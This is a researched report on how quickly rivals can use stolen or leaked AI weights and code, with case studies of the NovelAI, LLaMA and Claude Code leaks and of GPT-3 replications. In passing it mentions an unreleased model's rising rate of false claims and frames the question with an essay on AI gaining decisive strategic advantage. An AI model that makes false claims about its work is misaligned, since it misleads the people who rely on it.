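# How long it takes a rival to use stolen AI code, and what know-how the code leaves out

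## What can be stolen, and what stays with the people who made it

Companies that develop advanced AI keep much of their work secret, including their trained models, training software and research findings. Hackers, spies, careless employees and departing engineers can pass some of it to a rival, who then has to make it work. How much the leading company gains from secrecy, and a rival from theft, depends partly on how long that takes and how much unwritten engineering knowledge it requires. Sociologists and historians have studied the same problem in older technologies such as lasers and nuclear weapons, but the evidence on AI is newer and more limited.

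In 2019, a short online exchange under an essay by the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo framed the question in terms of speed. The essay, *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), considers the idea that the coming of AI might resemble the Industrial Revolution run 10 to 100 times faster. At that speed, a 30-year head start in the Industrial Revolution would correspond to a head start of 0.3 to 3 years in the AI era.

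One commenter argued that thirty years had been "plenty of time" to understand and replicate leaked or stolen knowledge, but that a slower team holding the leader's source code might find 3 years, and especially 0.3 years, too short to learn to use it "as skillfully as the leading team can". Someone replied that learning how stolen code works should speed up along with innovation in general. Automated testing, in which machines check whether a copy works, would help newcomers with the basics, and they could automate much of the tuning without knowing the code intimately. The replier partly conceded the point, though, saying that if AI can produce large numbers of designs to test, the shortage may be of engineers with an intuition for them. The first commenter agreed that this was the bottleneck.

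Neither side gave evidence, and the person who replied admitted they hadn't thought about it much. Kokotajlo later wrote that the essay's argument contained a big mistake. The commenters' question still applies, because it doesn't depend on anyone taking over the world.

### Lead and absorption time

In this report, the leader is the developer with the most capable system, and the follower is a rival trying to match it. The leader's *lead* is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level without theft. *Absorption time* is the time from when the follower obtains the code, weights or recipe to when it can use them about as well as their makers did.

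Followers catch up even without theft. Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, starts from the observation that once someone has demonstrated an AI capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Theft therefore helps only if the follower can absorb the stolen material faster than it could catch up without it. If the lead is 12 months and absorption takes 4, the follower reaches the leader's present level 8 months early, but is still behind because the leader has had those 4 months to advance. If absorption takes 14 months, the follower would have reached that level two months sooner without the stolen files. In these terms, the 2019 commenters disagreed about whether absorption time shrinks when leads do.

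A rival that has the code can often simply *run* the system, and for some purposes that is enough. *Reproducing* the system is a separate task, which means training one of equal ability. *Improving* on it is another, and a follower that can't do this will fall behind as soon as the stolen version goes out of date. Each of the three has its own absorption time. The same theft might let a follower run a model within days and leave it unable to build the next one for years.

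### What a thief can take

| Stolen asset | What the follower can do at once | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model | Run the model on its own chips and adapt it | A way to train the successor |
| Training code | Study the leader's methods and start adapting the software to its own machines | The data, the settings and the reasons behind the design |
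| Training recipe: data choices, settings, algorithms and order of steps | Plan a training run with much less trial and error | Processing power, data and engineers to carry it out |
| Harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can work as an agent | Attach it to a model it already has | A model good enough to make use of it |
| A single algorithmic insight, meaning a technique that makes AI better or cheaper to build | Try it in its own systems | A working implementation |

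The contrast between weights and insights comes from *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). According to the study, stolen weights give a thief immediate capability with no further research, while an insight gives a "generative advantage" that carries over from one generation of models to the next. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training a model on people's judgements of its answers. Someone who stole the technique before its publication would not have gained a model, but could have made every later model more usable. This advantage depends on having the processing power, data and engineering talent to use the insight, and a thief without them might do better to sell it.

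In practice the assets overlap. Weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them. A single training recipe exists as code, as internal documents and as knowledge in its developers' heads, so "stealing the recipe" can mean taking very different things. A copied code repository may show the settings that worked but none of the dozens that failed. The failures matter too. One theme in what experts told Brass-Gershovich and colleagues about insights was the importance of knowing what doesn't work.

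The same experts gave a reason to doubt that know-how is hard to transfer. Some insights are so tiny that they thought one of them, the attention mechanism of the transformer (the design behind modern language models), could have leaked through an overheard phone call. Other insights are training pipelines that run to tens of thousands of lines of code. A follower can certainly learn from a phone call what to try, but its engineers must still make it work, and the call doesn't settle whether they can or how soon. The RAND team did not try to measure the effect of any theft. Its 20 experts also came mostly from security, and the study lists AI research as an area of expertise for just one of them.

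### The laser that nobody could build from paper

*Tacit knowledge* is know-how that people use but have not written down, and sometimes cannot. Collins (2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with introducing the idea that scientists have it. Polanyi argued that to recognise or do something as a whole, a person relies on many details without attending to them, and so generally cannot list them. A cyclist, for example, relies on such details to stay upright. A manual written by the cyclist would leave them out, so someone who stole the manual would not get them.

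Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, had by then studied the subject for decades. He began with *The TEA Set* (Collins 1974), which traced how laboratories learned to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that works at atmospheric pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, had one running in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and he later did interviews at five in North America. The work was small-scale and cheap, with equipment costing perhaps £500 to £2,000.

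Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited, telephoned or exchanged staff with a laboratory that had a working laser, often repeatedly. One British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser, but it failed, they could not say why, and they gave up. Two attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the device also failed. But a person who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

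Some of the missing knowledge was withheld. A member of Origin told Collins that an article always contains enough to show you have done it but never enough for others to do it. Theft can get around that, but it helps much less with things the makers had not noticed themselves. One laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which a recipient found impossible. Another British group had filed electrodes roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both worked perfectly. Collins estimated the avoidable loss at perhaps six months and £2,000. A spy who copied every document in the source laboratory might well have come away with the same mistaken impression about precision.

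Collins cautioned that the field was new and experimental, and "probably untypically suitable" for his thesis. He did not claim that building a laser from written sources was impossible, and skilled outsiders could succeed by their own route. A British defence laboratory and a French one were at most six months behind Origin with the more advanced version. Unlike a rebuilt laser, which always differs slightly from the original, stolen code is an exact copy, so any know-how it leaves out can't be a detail of physical construction, such as how to file an electrode.

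The know-how that code leaves out may not be held by any single person. Taber (2013), reviewing a later book by Collins, describes Collins's view that an important part of tacit knowledge belongs to groups, and that this craft knowledge sometimes limits what one laboratory can pass to another without exchanging staff. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins compared science to learning a language or a culture. If Collins is right, a rival that hires away one engineer may gain less than it hopes.

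### What programmers know about their own programs

For software, the classic argument comes from the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur, who argued in *Programming as Theory Building* (1985) that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' minds, and that the program text and its documentation are by-products. By "theory" Naur meant the understanding that lets someone do a thing, explain it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program knows how each part relates to the outside world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change it when needs change.

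Naur's main case was a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can run. Group A had written a good one, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B had everything a thief could want: the annotated program text, full documentation, written design discussions and, by contract, personal advice from group A. In several major cases, it still proposed patches that ignored facilities already built into the compiler and discussed at length in the documentation. These patches would have wrecked the design, but group A spotted the problems at once and suggested simple fixes within the existing structure. Group B did get the compiler it wanted. Other programmers later took it over without group A's guidance, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible under the additions but was no longer useful.

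On this view, a program "dies" when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may still produce useful results, and the death shows only when someone asks for a change. Naur called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible". He advised a new team to discard the old program text and solve the problem from scratch, which he said would cost no more and perhaps less. Taken literally, this would make stolen source code nearly worthless to anyone who wanted to improve it.

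That claim is too strong. Naur's evidence is a handful of cases he knew personally or had heard about from people involved, and he conceded that the job would rarely fall to a team with no knowledge of the original theory. A follower in the same field as the leader starts with much of that knowledge. Naur was also judging elegance and long-term health, but a thief in a hurry can live with ugly patches, particularly if the system will be obsolete in a year.

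The compiler case suggests a limit to how much automated testing can shorten absorption. Naur accepted that programmers can usually make a given change in many ways that all produce the correct outward behaviour, and that only someone with the theory of the program can tell a natural extension from a patch that will cause trouble later. Both would pass a test of outward behaviour. Testing should therefore help most with getting stolen code to run, and least with the judgement needed to build on it.

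### The case that followers lack chips

Perhaps none of this matters much, because equipment is what holds followers back. Another commenter in the 2019 thread recalled the age of battleships, when a better design seemed to bring little lasting advantage because everyone with the shipyards to build it switched to it and the race began again.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) makes a similar argument about AI, with *compute*, the processing power available for experiments, training and running models, in place of shipyards. In 2025 the American developer Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. But know-how seems to spread fast. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release. Even a follower that instantly understood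 a rival's new methods would have to train a new model. Epoch AI assumes for the sake of argument that this takes about three months, during which the leader would keep advancing.

Compute and know-how are partly interchangeable, though, which makes the two explanations hard to separate. According to a figure that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite, better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a tenfold shortage of compute equals a little over two years of algorithmic progress. They point to the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose models came close to leading American ones on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the training compute. Compute can also make up for missing know-how. MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for final training runs. Epoch AI reads this as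 a sign that followers still have to experiment even when they copy. It could equally be because they don't know what the leader's engineers know, since a good recipe and a record of what failed would make many of those experiments unnecessary.

Epoch AI was writing about rivals who learn by legal means or by training on a leader's outputs, and it acknowledges that the evidence is limited. The effect of theft depends on what is stolen. A rival with stolen weights can skip the training run and needs only enough chips to run the model. If only the recipe is stolen, the rival must still pay for all of the training, and without enough chips it couldn't train the model even if it understood every line of the recipe.

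## Three leaks of AI systems: NovelAI, LLaMA and Claude Code

Between 2022 and 2026, parts of three AI developers' working systems leaked onto the public internet. NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, had the weights and code of its image model leaked. The weights of LLaMA, Meta's family of language models, also leaked, as did the source code of Claude Code, the harness that turns Anthropic's Claude models into a coding agent. Each time, large numbers of outsiders had the files within days at most, and many of them posted their progress. A company studying the same files in private would leave much less of a trace, so most of the evidence concerns hobbyists, academics and small firms.

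| | NovelAI | LLaMA | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| What escaped | Image-model weights and software | Weights of language models in four sizes | About 512,000 lines of harness code |
| What did not | The training images | The training data | Model weights, the working code of many unreleased features, anything on Anthropic's servers |
| First public copy | About 6 October 2022 | 3 March 2023 | 31 March 2026 |
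| First adaptation | Support in a public Stable Diffusion tool, within days | llama.cpp, 10 March 2023 | Partial rewrite in Python, 31 March 2026 |
| First to match or beat the original | Anything V3 (November 2022), in many users' opinion | MPT-7B (5 May 2023), for the smallest model only | None on record |

### Image and language models, 2022 and 2023

On 3 October 2022, NovelAI launched a version of Stable Diffusion, a freely available image model, that it had adapted to draw in an anime style. Three days later an intruder broke into its code repositories, and the weights and software were soon circulating on file-sharing networks. Many people could use them almost at once, because the model had nearly the same structure as Stable Diffusion, which hobbyists already ran at home. Within days, the most popular program for running Stable Diffusion, a web interface by a developer known as AUTOMATIC1111,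 could load the leaked model and imitate its special features.

Reproducing NovelAI's pictures with the leaked copy took some know-how. NovelAI's software read the user's prompt from the next-to-last layer of the component that interprets text, while standard Stable Diffusion used the last. A copy with the wrong setting still drew pictures, but they differed from NovelAI's. Users checked their setup by generating an agreed test picture with the same prompt, settings and random seed as the original, then comparing the two. Few tests of a copy are that easy and decisive. NovelAI also shortened the search for the right setup by publishing an account of its main techniques on 11 October, five days after the break-in.

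People then blended the leaked weights with other models or trained them further. Anything V3, released in November 2022, became one of the most popular models for anime pictures, and users widely believed it was descended from the leak. There was no standard test, so whether it was better than the original was a matter of taste. The leak became less useful in November 2023, when NovelAI moved to Stable Diffusion XL, a larger model with a different structure, because the old weights couldn't simply be transferred to it.

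Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights, and gave it to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone publicly posted a download link. A week later the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, which ran the smaller models on a laptop by storing each weight in about 4 bits instead of 16. Gerganov wrote at the time that the program had taken an evening to write and might not work correctly. It did work, but it took only an evening because Gerganov had already spent months writing the underlying software to run a speech-recognition model.

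Alpaca followed on 13 March. A Stanford team made it for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model. In the team's own blind comparison, Alpaca's answers won 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. On 30 March, a group led by Berkeley researchers released Vicuna, a larger LLaMA trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The group used GPT-4 to grade Vicuna's answers, which reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, but called this test non-scientific.

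Alpaca and Vicuna were both distilled, so part of their skill came from OpenAI's models. They were much better at sounding like a helpful assistant than at giving correct answers. Alpaca named the wrong city as the capital of Tanzania, and Vicuna struggled with reasoning and mathematics. Neither team needed a leak, because university researchers could get LLaMA by applying to Meta. The leak let people without that access repeat the work.

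None of this showed anyone how to train a LLaMA model. The first openly available model to match the smallest LLaMA was probably MPT-7B, which the start-up MosaicML released on 5 May, ten weeks after Meta's announcement. MosaicML trained it from scratch in nine and a half days for about $200,000, using its own training software and data mixture. People were running LLaMA on laptops within a week of the leak, but the stolen weights did not help MosaicML build its equivalent.

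### What got out of Claude Code

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of Claude Code with a debugging file that should have stayed inside the company. Users normally receive the program in a compressed form that is hard to read, but this file made it possible to recover the original code. The security researcher Chaofan Shou announced the find at 4:23 a.m. New York time, according to johnson00111's *Anatomy of the Claude Code Leak*, a detailed personal analysis of the code. Kilo's *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline from the maker of a competing tool, gives the size as roughly 512,000 lines in about 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error and sent takedown notices. GitHub, the main site for sharing code, disabled more than 8,100 repositories, but the files had already spread too widely to recall.

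The package did not contain the weights of the Claude models (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*). It also contained less of Anthropic's future products than the headlines implied. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* described dozens of unreleased capabilities that appeared to be fully built, but johnson00111 counted 108 modules whose working code Anthropic's build process had removed before release, leaving only names and connecting points. A rival could learn that Anthropic planned an assistant that works in the background while the user is away, and some of its design, but would have to write most of it itself.

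Some of Claude Code's behaviour also depends on settings that Anthropic can change remotely. The program checks for these settings every hour, and a copy of the code doesn't include them or the reasons for changing them.

Even without the leak, rivals could run Claude Code and learn a good deal by watching what it did. Axios noted that outside developers had reverse-engineered it before, and according to Nolan, an early version had exposed its source in a similar accident in February 2025. The new leak added a readable, commented, nearly complete account of how a mature version worked, which should have helped rivals most in reproducing the harness and improving on it.

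### Seven hours, then three days

The best-known copy is Claw Code. Its author, Sigrid Jin, was an unusually heavy user of Claude Code. An article that Jin quotes in the project's early description put Jin's use in the previous year at 25 billion tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure usage. According to johnson00111, Jin woke at 4 a.m. to news of the leak. Jin's girlfriend worried that Anthropic might take legal action just because the code was on Jin's computer, so Jin started rewriting it and had a Python version by sunrise. Jin used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for the rewriting, with an add-on that ran agents in parallel and kept them working in a loop with checks. Claw Code's revision history (2026) dates the Python version to 8:16 a.m. Pacific time, a little under seven hours after Shou's post.

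Kilo reported that Jin had rewritten "the entire codebase", and quoted the software writer Gergely Orosz saying that AI agents could do this in "a trivial amount of time". In the project's own documents, however, Jin called the Python version a functional foundation and promised a much more capable one. johnson00111 found that it covered the scaffolding of the harness but could not yet fully replace the original. According to UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the guide to the project's later form, the main program is a separate version in Rust, a language suited to fast programs, and the Python code is kept alongside it for reference.

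The Rust version also began on the day of the leak. Its developers described the first milestone in *Rust port foundation* (2026) as scaffolding and "not full feature parity". The main program was a placeholder, and one component read Anthropic's original source files directly. A day later, the developers compared their version with the original in *PARITY Gap Analysis* (2026). They judged that it had a solid core, including basic conversation, session handling and the connection to Anthropic's models, but was "materially behind" in six areas. It had far fewer tools and effectively no plugins. It could read a user's settings for hooks, which are commands that run automatically before or after the agent acts, but mostly didn't run the hooks.

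On 3 April, a Claw Code update (2026) added ten tools, bringing the total from 28 to 38 of the original's 40. Each new tool had a full description for the model to read, but the code behind it was only a stub, a placeholder that does none of the real work. According to the update's note, all tests passed. Anyone judging the copy by its tool count or test results would have thought it nearly finished.

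They replaced at least some of the stubs later the same day. By then, according to Claw Code's *Parity Status* (2026), three contributors had made 292 updates in four calendar days and written 48,599 lines of Rust, just under a tenth of the length of the original. Line counts in different languages give an idea of scale but don't measure completeness. The team tested the program's behaviour with ten scripted scenarios, run against a simulated version of Anthropic's model service. By johnson00111's count, Claude Code puts a shell command through 23 security checks before running it, so ten scenarios could have tested only a small part of what it does.

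Automated checks sped up the work because agents could write code, see that it failed and try again without waiting for a person. But the developers first had to decide what to check, and most of their work was reading the original closely enough to do so. NovelAI's users had an easier time because they could confirm nearly everything from one matching picture. No single output can show that one agent harness behaves like another over hours of work on an unfamiliar program.

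In a second rewrite, a developer called Kuberwastaken had one AI agent read the leaked source and write detailed specifications of how it behaved. Another agent then wrote a Rust version from those specifications without seeing the original. The aim was to avoid infringing copyright, which protects the wording of code and not the ideas in it, and johnson00111 thought the method was legally sound. The rewrite was also in effect an experiment on tacit knowledge, because the second agent received only what the first could put into words. Nobody seems to have measured how well the Rust version worked.

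### No measured gain

Even after four months, no clone of Claude Code appears to have a published score on a standard test of programming tasks. The closest thing is devswha's *claw-bench*, which compared Claw Code with the original on one machine. Claw Code started in 1.2 milliseconds, compared with 86.4 for Claude Code, took up 13 megabytes of disk space instead of 218, and used about a fiftieth of the memory when idle. These are real improvements, but they reflect how the programs are built, not how well they write software. The *claw-bench* project also includes scripts, labelled experimental, for running both programs on programming benchmarks, but it gives no results from them.

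*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026), which despite its name is not about Claw Code, tests general-purpose harnesses on 350 real software problems under the same conditions. Someone could use a test like this to compare a clone of Claude Code with the original. Until then, the claim that AI agents copied Claude Code in hours, or even months, is unproven for what users care about most, which is how well it solves such problems.

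Results from Terminal-Bench suggest that a rival with an adequate harness of its own would have gained a few points on that test, or perhaps nothing, from a flawless copy of someone else's. The benchmark scores agents on tasks in a computer's command line and lists the same models in different harnesses. In June 2026, Claude 5 Fable scored 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2, the benchmark team's own harness. Each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference could be chance. The gap was larger for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which scored 83.4% in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 78.2% in Terminus 2.

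Mini-SWE-Agent, an even smaller harness built for research, is further evidence of this. Its core is about 100 lines, and its developers report that it solves over 74% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of software repairs. Claude Code's reported figure from the spring of 2026 was 72.7%. Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026), who collected these numbers in *Harness Engineering*, warn against ranking the two because the developers reported their own results and used different models. They analyzed the source code of eleven harnesses and think most of the extra code in the commercial ones serves purposes that benchmarks don't measure, such as safety, cost control and recovery from errors.

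If the value of Claude Code lies in things that benchmarks don't measure, a rival could have gained from the leak without any change in its scores. OpenAI or Google would also have strong reasons not to announce such a gain. The lack of a measured gain is a reason to distrust claims of a large one, but it doesn't rule out a gain that went unnoticed.

### What readers found in the code

On 14 April, two weeks after the leak, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published *Dive into Claude Code*, an academic study of the exposed version. They found that the program is built around a simple loop, which calls the model, runs whatever tool the model selects, passes back the result and repeats. The loop was no secret, since all eleven harnesses that Barbaste and colleagues examined use some variation of the same published pattern. Most of the half-million lines deal with everything around the loop,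 such as a seven-mode permission system and five successive methods of shortening a long conversation to fit what the model can read at once. Liu and colleagues cite a community estimate that only about 1.6% of the code has to do with the AI's decisions.

So the leak revealed an accumulation of repairs, not a single brilliant idea that someone could give away in a phone call. johnson00111 describes one repair in the code that shortens long conversations. The program kept retrying this step when it failed, so in 1,279 sessions it had failed at least 50 times in a row, and in the worst case 3,272 times. This wasted around 250,000 calls to the model per day. Anthropic fixed the problem with three lines of code that made the program give up after three failures. A comment next to the fix recorded the date and the figures.

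Other parts of the code hold similar lessons. It tracks 14 ways a small change can invalidate the stored copy of a prompt and make the next call more expensive. One check on shell commands guards against a trick found in an outside security audit. The files also record that the rate of false claims rose from 16.7% in one version of an unreleased model to 29–30% in a later one. Stolen code can therefore reveal what went wrong, at least if its developers leave thorough comments.

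A rival that reads about the retry bug can avoid it from the first day. But Anthropic found the bug in records from many thousands of real sessions, and the rival doesn't get those records. It will have to find the next bug with its own users, if it has enough of them. Collins's laser builders didn't have to deal with this kind of know-how. Somebody at Anthropic wrote it down, which is hard to do with a physical skill or an unnoticed habit. But Anthropic keeps learning more, and the leak contains only what it had learned by the end of March.

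The reasons behind the design are harder to judge. Liu and colleagues traced the code back to thirteen design principles, which is close to what Naur meant by a program's theory. But they also used guidance and research that Anthropic had published, which supplied some of the most useful reasons. For instance, Anthropic had found that users approve 93% of the permission requests they see, so adding more requests would not protect them. That explains why the company turned to automatic classifiers and to restricted areas where the agent can work freely. Someone with only the code would see the classifiers but have to guess why Anthropic used them.

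There is one anecdote about whether an outsider who has read the code can change it well. In a popular post in the days after the leak, a Reddit user said they had used Codex and the leaked source to find and patch the cause of a fault that was quickly using up users' tokens. If so, a stranger with an AI agent fixed within days a fault that the code's makers had not, which is more than Naur would have expected. However, it was a single fault with a visible symptom, and nobody has reported whether the patch caused trouble elsewhere.

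The makers' advantage over a thief may also be smaller when AI wrote the original code. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, has said that Claude Code wrote all of Cherny's recent contributions to it. Engineers who work this way may remember less of the program's detail and may rely on an agent to explain it. A thief could ask a similar agent the same questions. Nobody has tested how much this reduces the makers' advantage, but it would help a thief most with the details of the code and least with knowing what users need.

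### Features that rivals adopted

Competitors copied parts of Claude Code that spring. Barbaste and colleagues compared their April 2026 copies of eight harnesses with the July versions, or in Claude Code's case with what could be learned about later releases. In the April edition of the study, they thought most similarities between harnesses came from developers reaching the same solution independently. By July they could trace imitation in the code. OpenAI's Codex had copied the exact names of Claude Code's hooks and some features of its planning mode, and it could import a user's old Claude Code sessions. OpenHands, an open-source harness, had adopted Claude Code's plugin format and its way of separating the fixed part of a prompt from the part that changes.

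In the three months, the number of systems whose harness tells the model about a tool only when it's needed rose from one to three. Claude Code had been the only system to use a second AI model to decide whether an action is safe enough to approve, and Codex began doing so too. Barbaste and colleagues concluded that a distinctive feature in this field now loses half its competitive value within weeks.

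Most of this probably didn't come from the leak. People who write hooks and plugins have to know the names and formats, so these were never secret. Importing a user's sessions requires only the files that Claude Code leaves on the user's disk. The separation of fixed and changing text in prompts is more likely to have come from the leak, because johnson00111 lists it among the mechanisms that the leak exposed in detail. However, the study doesn't say where the OpenHands developers got the idea.

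Timing doesn't settle the matter either, because the April copies date from after the leak and there is no earlier quarter to compare them with. Developers also borrowed just as freely from open-source programs. The source code of Hermes, another open-source harness, credits ideas to four others, none of which is Claude Code. Of the four big model developers in the study, only Anthropic kept its harness closed. Codex and the harnesses from Google and the French developer Mistral were all open source at the time. These rivals had been competing with Anthropic while publishing their own code, which suggests they didn't think their advantage lay in the code.

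### Keeping up with later versions

Anthropic kept updating Claude Code while people copied the leaked version, 2.1.88, and had reached 2.1.206 by July. Barbaste and colleagues had to keep using the March source because it was the newest they could get, and they call their Claude Code analysis the least reproducible part of their study. They found that lists of tools and features went out of date within weeks, while descriptions of the basic structure lasted. Even so, three of the general observations in their April edition needed substantial revision by July.

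Claude Code's competitors also grew. The source code of Codex nearly doubled in one quarter, from 621,000 lines to about 1.12 million, and Mistral's harness grew by 77%. A team that had needed until the summer to understand every line of the March leak would have learned a version of Claude Code that was already out of date.

New models make the problem worse, because a harness and its model have to be compatible. The evaluation study *Permission Denied* (2026) had settled on version 2.1.206 of Anthropic's own harness for its tests when Anthropic released a new model, Claude Opus 5. That version did not recognise the model's name, and its requests failed before the model returned any usable answer. Anthropic added support in version 2.1.219, and the researchers used 2.1.220 for that model only.

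Anyone maintaining a clone could probably add a model's name in an afternoon, but retuning the harness to suit the model is a bigger job. OpenAI sends Codex separate instructions for each model from its servers, so it can adjust the harness on the day a model comes out without users installing anything. Barbaste and colleagues found that independent developers could match most of the optimisations in the vendors' harnesses if they were willing to maintain special code for every model. They could not match this cycle of updates, because it depends on having the next model before everyone else does.

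## Rebuilding from a published description: GPT-3 and reasoning models

The people who copied NovelAI's image model and Claude Code had the original files. More often, a follower has only what the leader has published, such as a research paper or a blog post with test scores, and must work out the rest. The time this takes is a rough limit on how much time the missing files would save. If a capable team can fill the gaps in two months, stealing the code saves about two months.

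### The first models to match GPT-3

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, in May 2020. The paper covered the model's structure, its training process and the main settings. OpenAI kept the weights and the training code private, so anyone rebuilding the model had to write their own software, gather their own text and pay for their own training run.

| Model | Developer | Date | Compared with GPT-3 | Who could get the weights |
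|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | Finished December 2020, made public December 2021 | Better | Nobody outside |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up | August 2021 | Similar | Nobody outside |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | EleutherAI, an independent research collective | February 2022 | Worse | Anyone |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | Much better | Nobody outside |
| OPT-175B | Meta | May 2022 | Slightly worse on tests | Approved researchers |
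| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI | August 2022 | Probably better | Approved applicants |

Most of these comparisons come from *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022), a set of case studies that Ben Cottier wrote as a fellow at the think tank Rethink Priorities. DeepMind was the fastest, with a better model, Gopher, seven months after GPT-3. It had begun scaling up its language models before GPT-3 came out. It kept Gopher secret for a year, so judging by public releases, it appeared to be 19 months behind.

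Only EleutherAI and Meta set out to copy GPT-3 itself, as far as Cottier knew. EleutherAI got only as far as a model with 20 billion weights. Meta succeeded after 23 months, by Cottier's count, with OPT-175B. It was about 2% less accurate than GPT-3 on average across 14 tests, the largest gap Cottier's definition allowed. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) reported that the model roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks when given no worked examples, but lagged behind it when given a few. Users complained that OPT-175B was much worse than GPT-3 in practice, and Cottier later wrote that it probably shouldn't have counted as a successful replication.

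### What held the followers up

Cottier concluded that the biggest obstacle for followers was the cost of compute, and the second biggest was finding people with the right experience. GPT-3's final training run used an estimated $12 million of compute, and the whole project used about $49 million, including experiments and failed attempts. By the time Meta trained OPT-175B, the equivalent figures had fallen to $1.7 million and $6 million, mainly because chips had improved.

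Cottier also estimated how far money could make up for missing skill. With about $2 million to spend on compute, only the top three to seven AI laboratories had the people and equipment to replicate GPT-3. A team with about $10 million could afford more failures and less efficient training, so it would need only about four people with a combined two years' experience of training models with at least a billion weights.

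Google and DeepMind already had the chips, the engineers and the means to collect the data, so neither shortage explains why Google took about 18 months to surpass GPT-3. Cottier thinks that before GPT-3 they did not appreciate how useful such a model would be or how predictably larger models improve. DeepMind had been paying more attention to this than Google. Cottier guessed that if OpenAI had published nothing, someone else would have made the same discovery about six months later, with a range of one to 18 months.

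By Cottier's estimates, the details that OpenAI left out caused surprisingly short delays. The lack of freely available training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, which had fewer people and less money, by about two months. EleutherAI lost about four more weeks because it had no large dataset and no ready-made code for preparing one. But it saved about a month by copying the settings in OpenAI's paper instead of searching for its own.

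So a thief who handed OpenAI's code and data to EleutherAI might have saved it three months. EleutherAI still couldn't have trained a GPT-3, because it had less than a third of the necessary compute. These figures are one researcher's best guesses, and some of the ranges are very wide. The two-month delay, for example, could have been anything from one month to six. Cottier also didn't study leaks or espionage, which seemed to have played no part in the spread of these models.

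The 23 months reflect when Meta started more than how hard GPT-3 was to copy. Meta took about 78 days from the start of its project to a finished model, compared with about 92 days for GPT-3 itself.

### Meta's logbook

The training ran into problems during those 78 days. Meta released the team's logbook, 114 pages of notes by the engineers who kept the training going. Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* (2022) explains that the company wanted to help other researchers and to show how much human effort a run takes when the machines or the training become unstable. Few developers have done the same. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), from a Spanish team, notes that others had released complete logbooks only "on rare occasions".

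*Infrastructure and platforms for training*, a set of university course notes that quotes the logbook, reports that the team had 1,024 chips for three months and that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. The engineers had no time to search widely for good settings, so they stayed as close as they could to what other teams had published. Even so, settings that worked on small models didn't always work on large ones. A bug in the code that splits calculations across chips spoiled some of the early runs. The engineers gave up on their first full-scale attempt, run 11, and started a new series, run 12.

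The final run lasted from 5 November 2021 to 6 January 2022 and used 992 chips. According to Zhang and colleagues, hardware failures forced the engineers to stop, test the machines and restart by hand at least 35 times. They estimated that the system restarted itself at least 70 more times, and the engineers replaced over 100 machines. The reference page *OPT-175B* calculates from the amount of computation and the speed of the chips that the job was running only 52% to 59% of the time.

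The training itself also went wrong. The model's loss, which measures its errors, sometimes shot up when it should have been falling. The engineers found that they could usually recover by restarting from an earlier saved copy and lowering the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights. To tell which copies were safe to restart from, they watched two internal signals that tended to go wrong along with the loss. Early in the run, they cut the limit on the size of each update from 1.0 to 0.3. They also tried a simpler method of updating the weights, but progress stalled and they switched back.

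Some of the team's choices would look arbitrary to anyone without the notes. Zhang and colleagues left out parts of a public text collection because those parts seemed to make training unstable in tests on a much smaller model. They used an older mathematical function inside the network because they couldn't get a newer one to work with low-precision arithmetic, according to *Lessons from OPT logbook*.

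Engineers have since built much of this know-how into software. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that training Llama 3, a later Meta model, on 16,384 chips was interrupted 466 times in 54 days. Automation handled about 99% of the unplanned interruptions. Argonne National Laboratory's course *Pretraining LLMs* (2026), written for supercomputer users who may never have trained a large language model, covers hardware failures, saved copies and automatic restarts. A follower today can skip much of what Meta's engineers had to learn over the winter of 2021.

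### AlphaFold 2 from an outline

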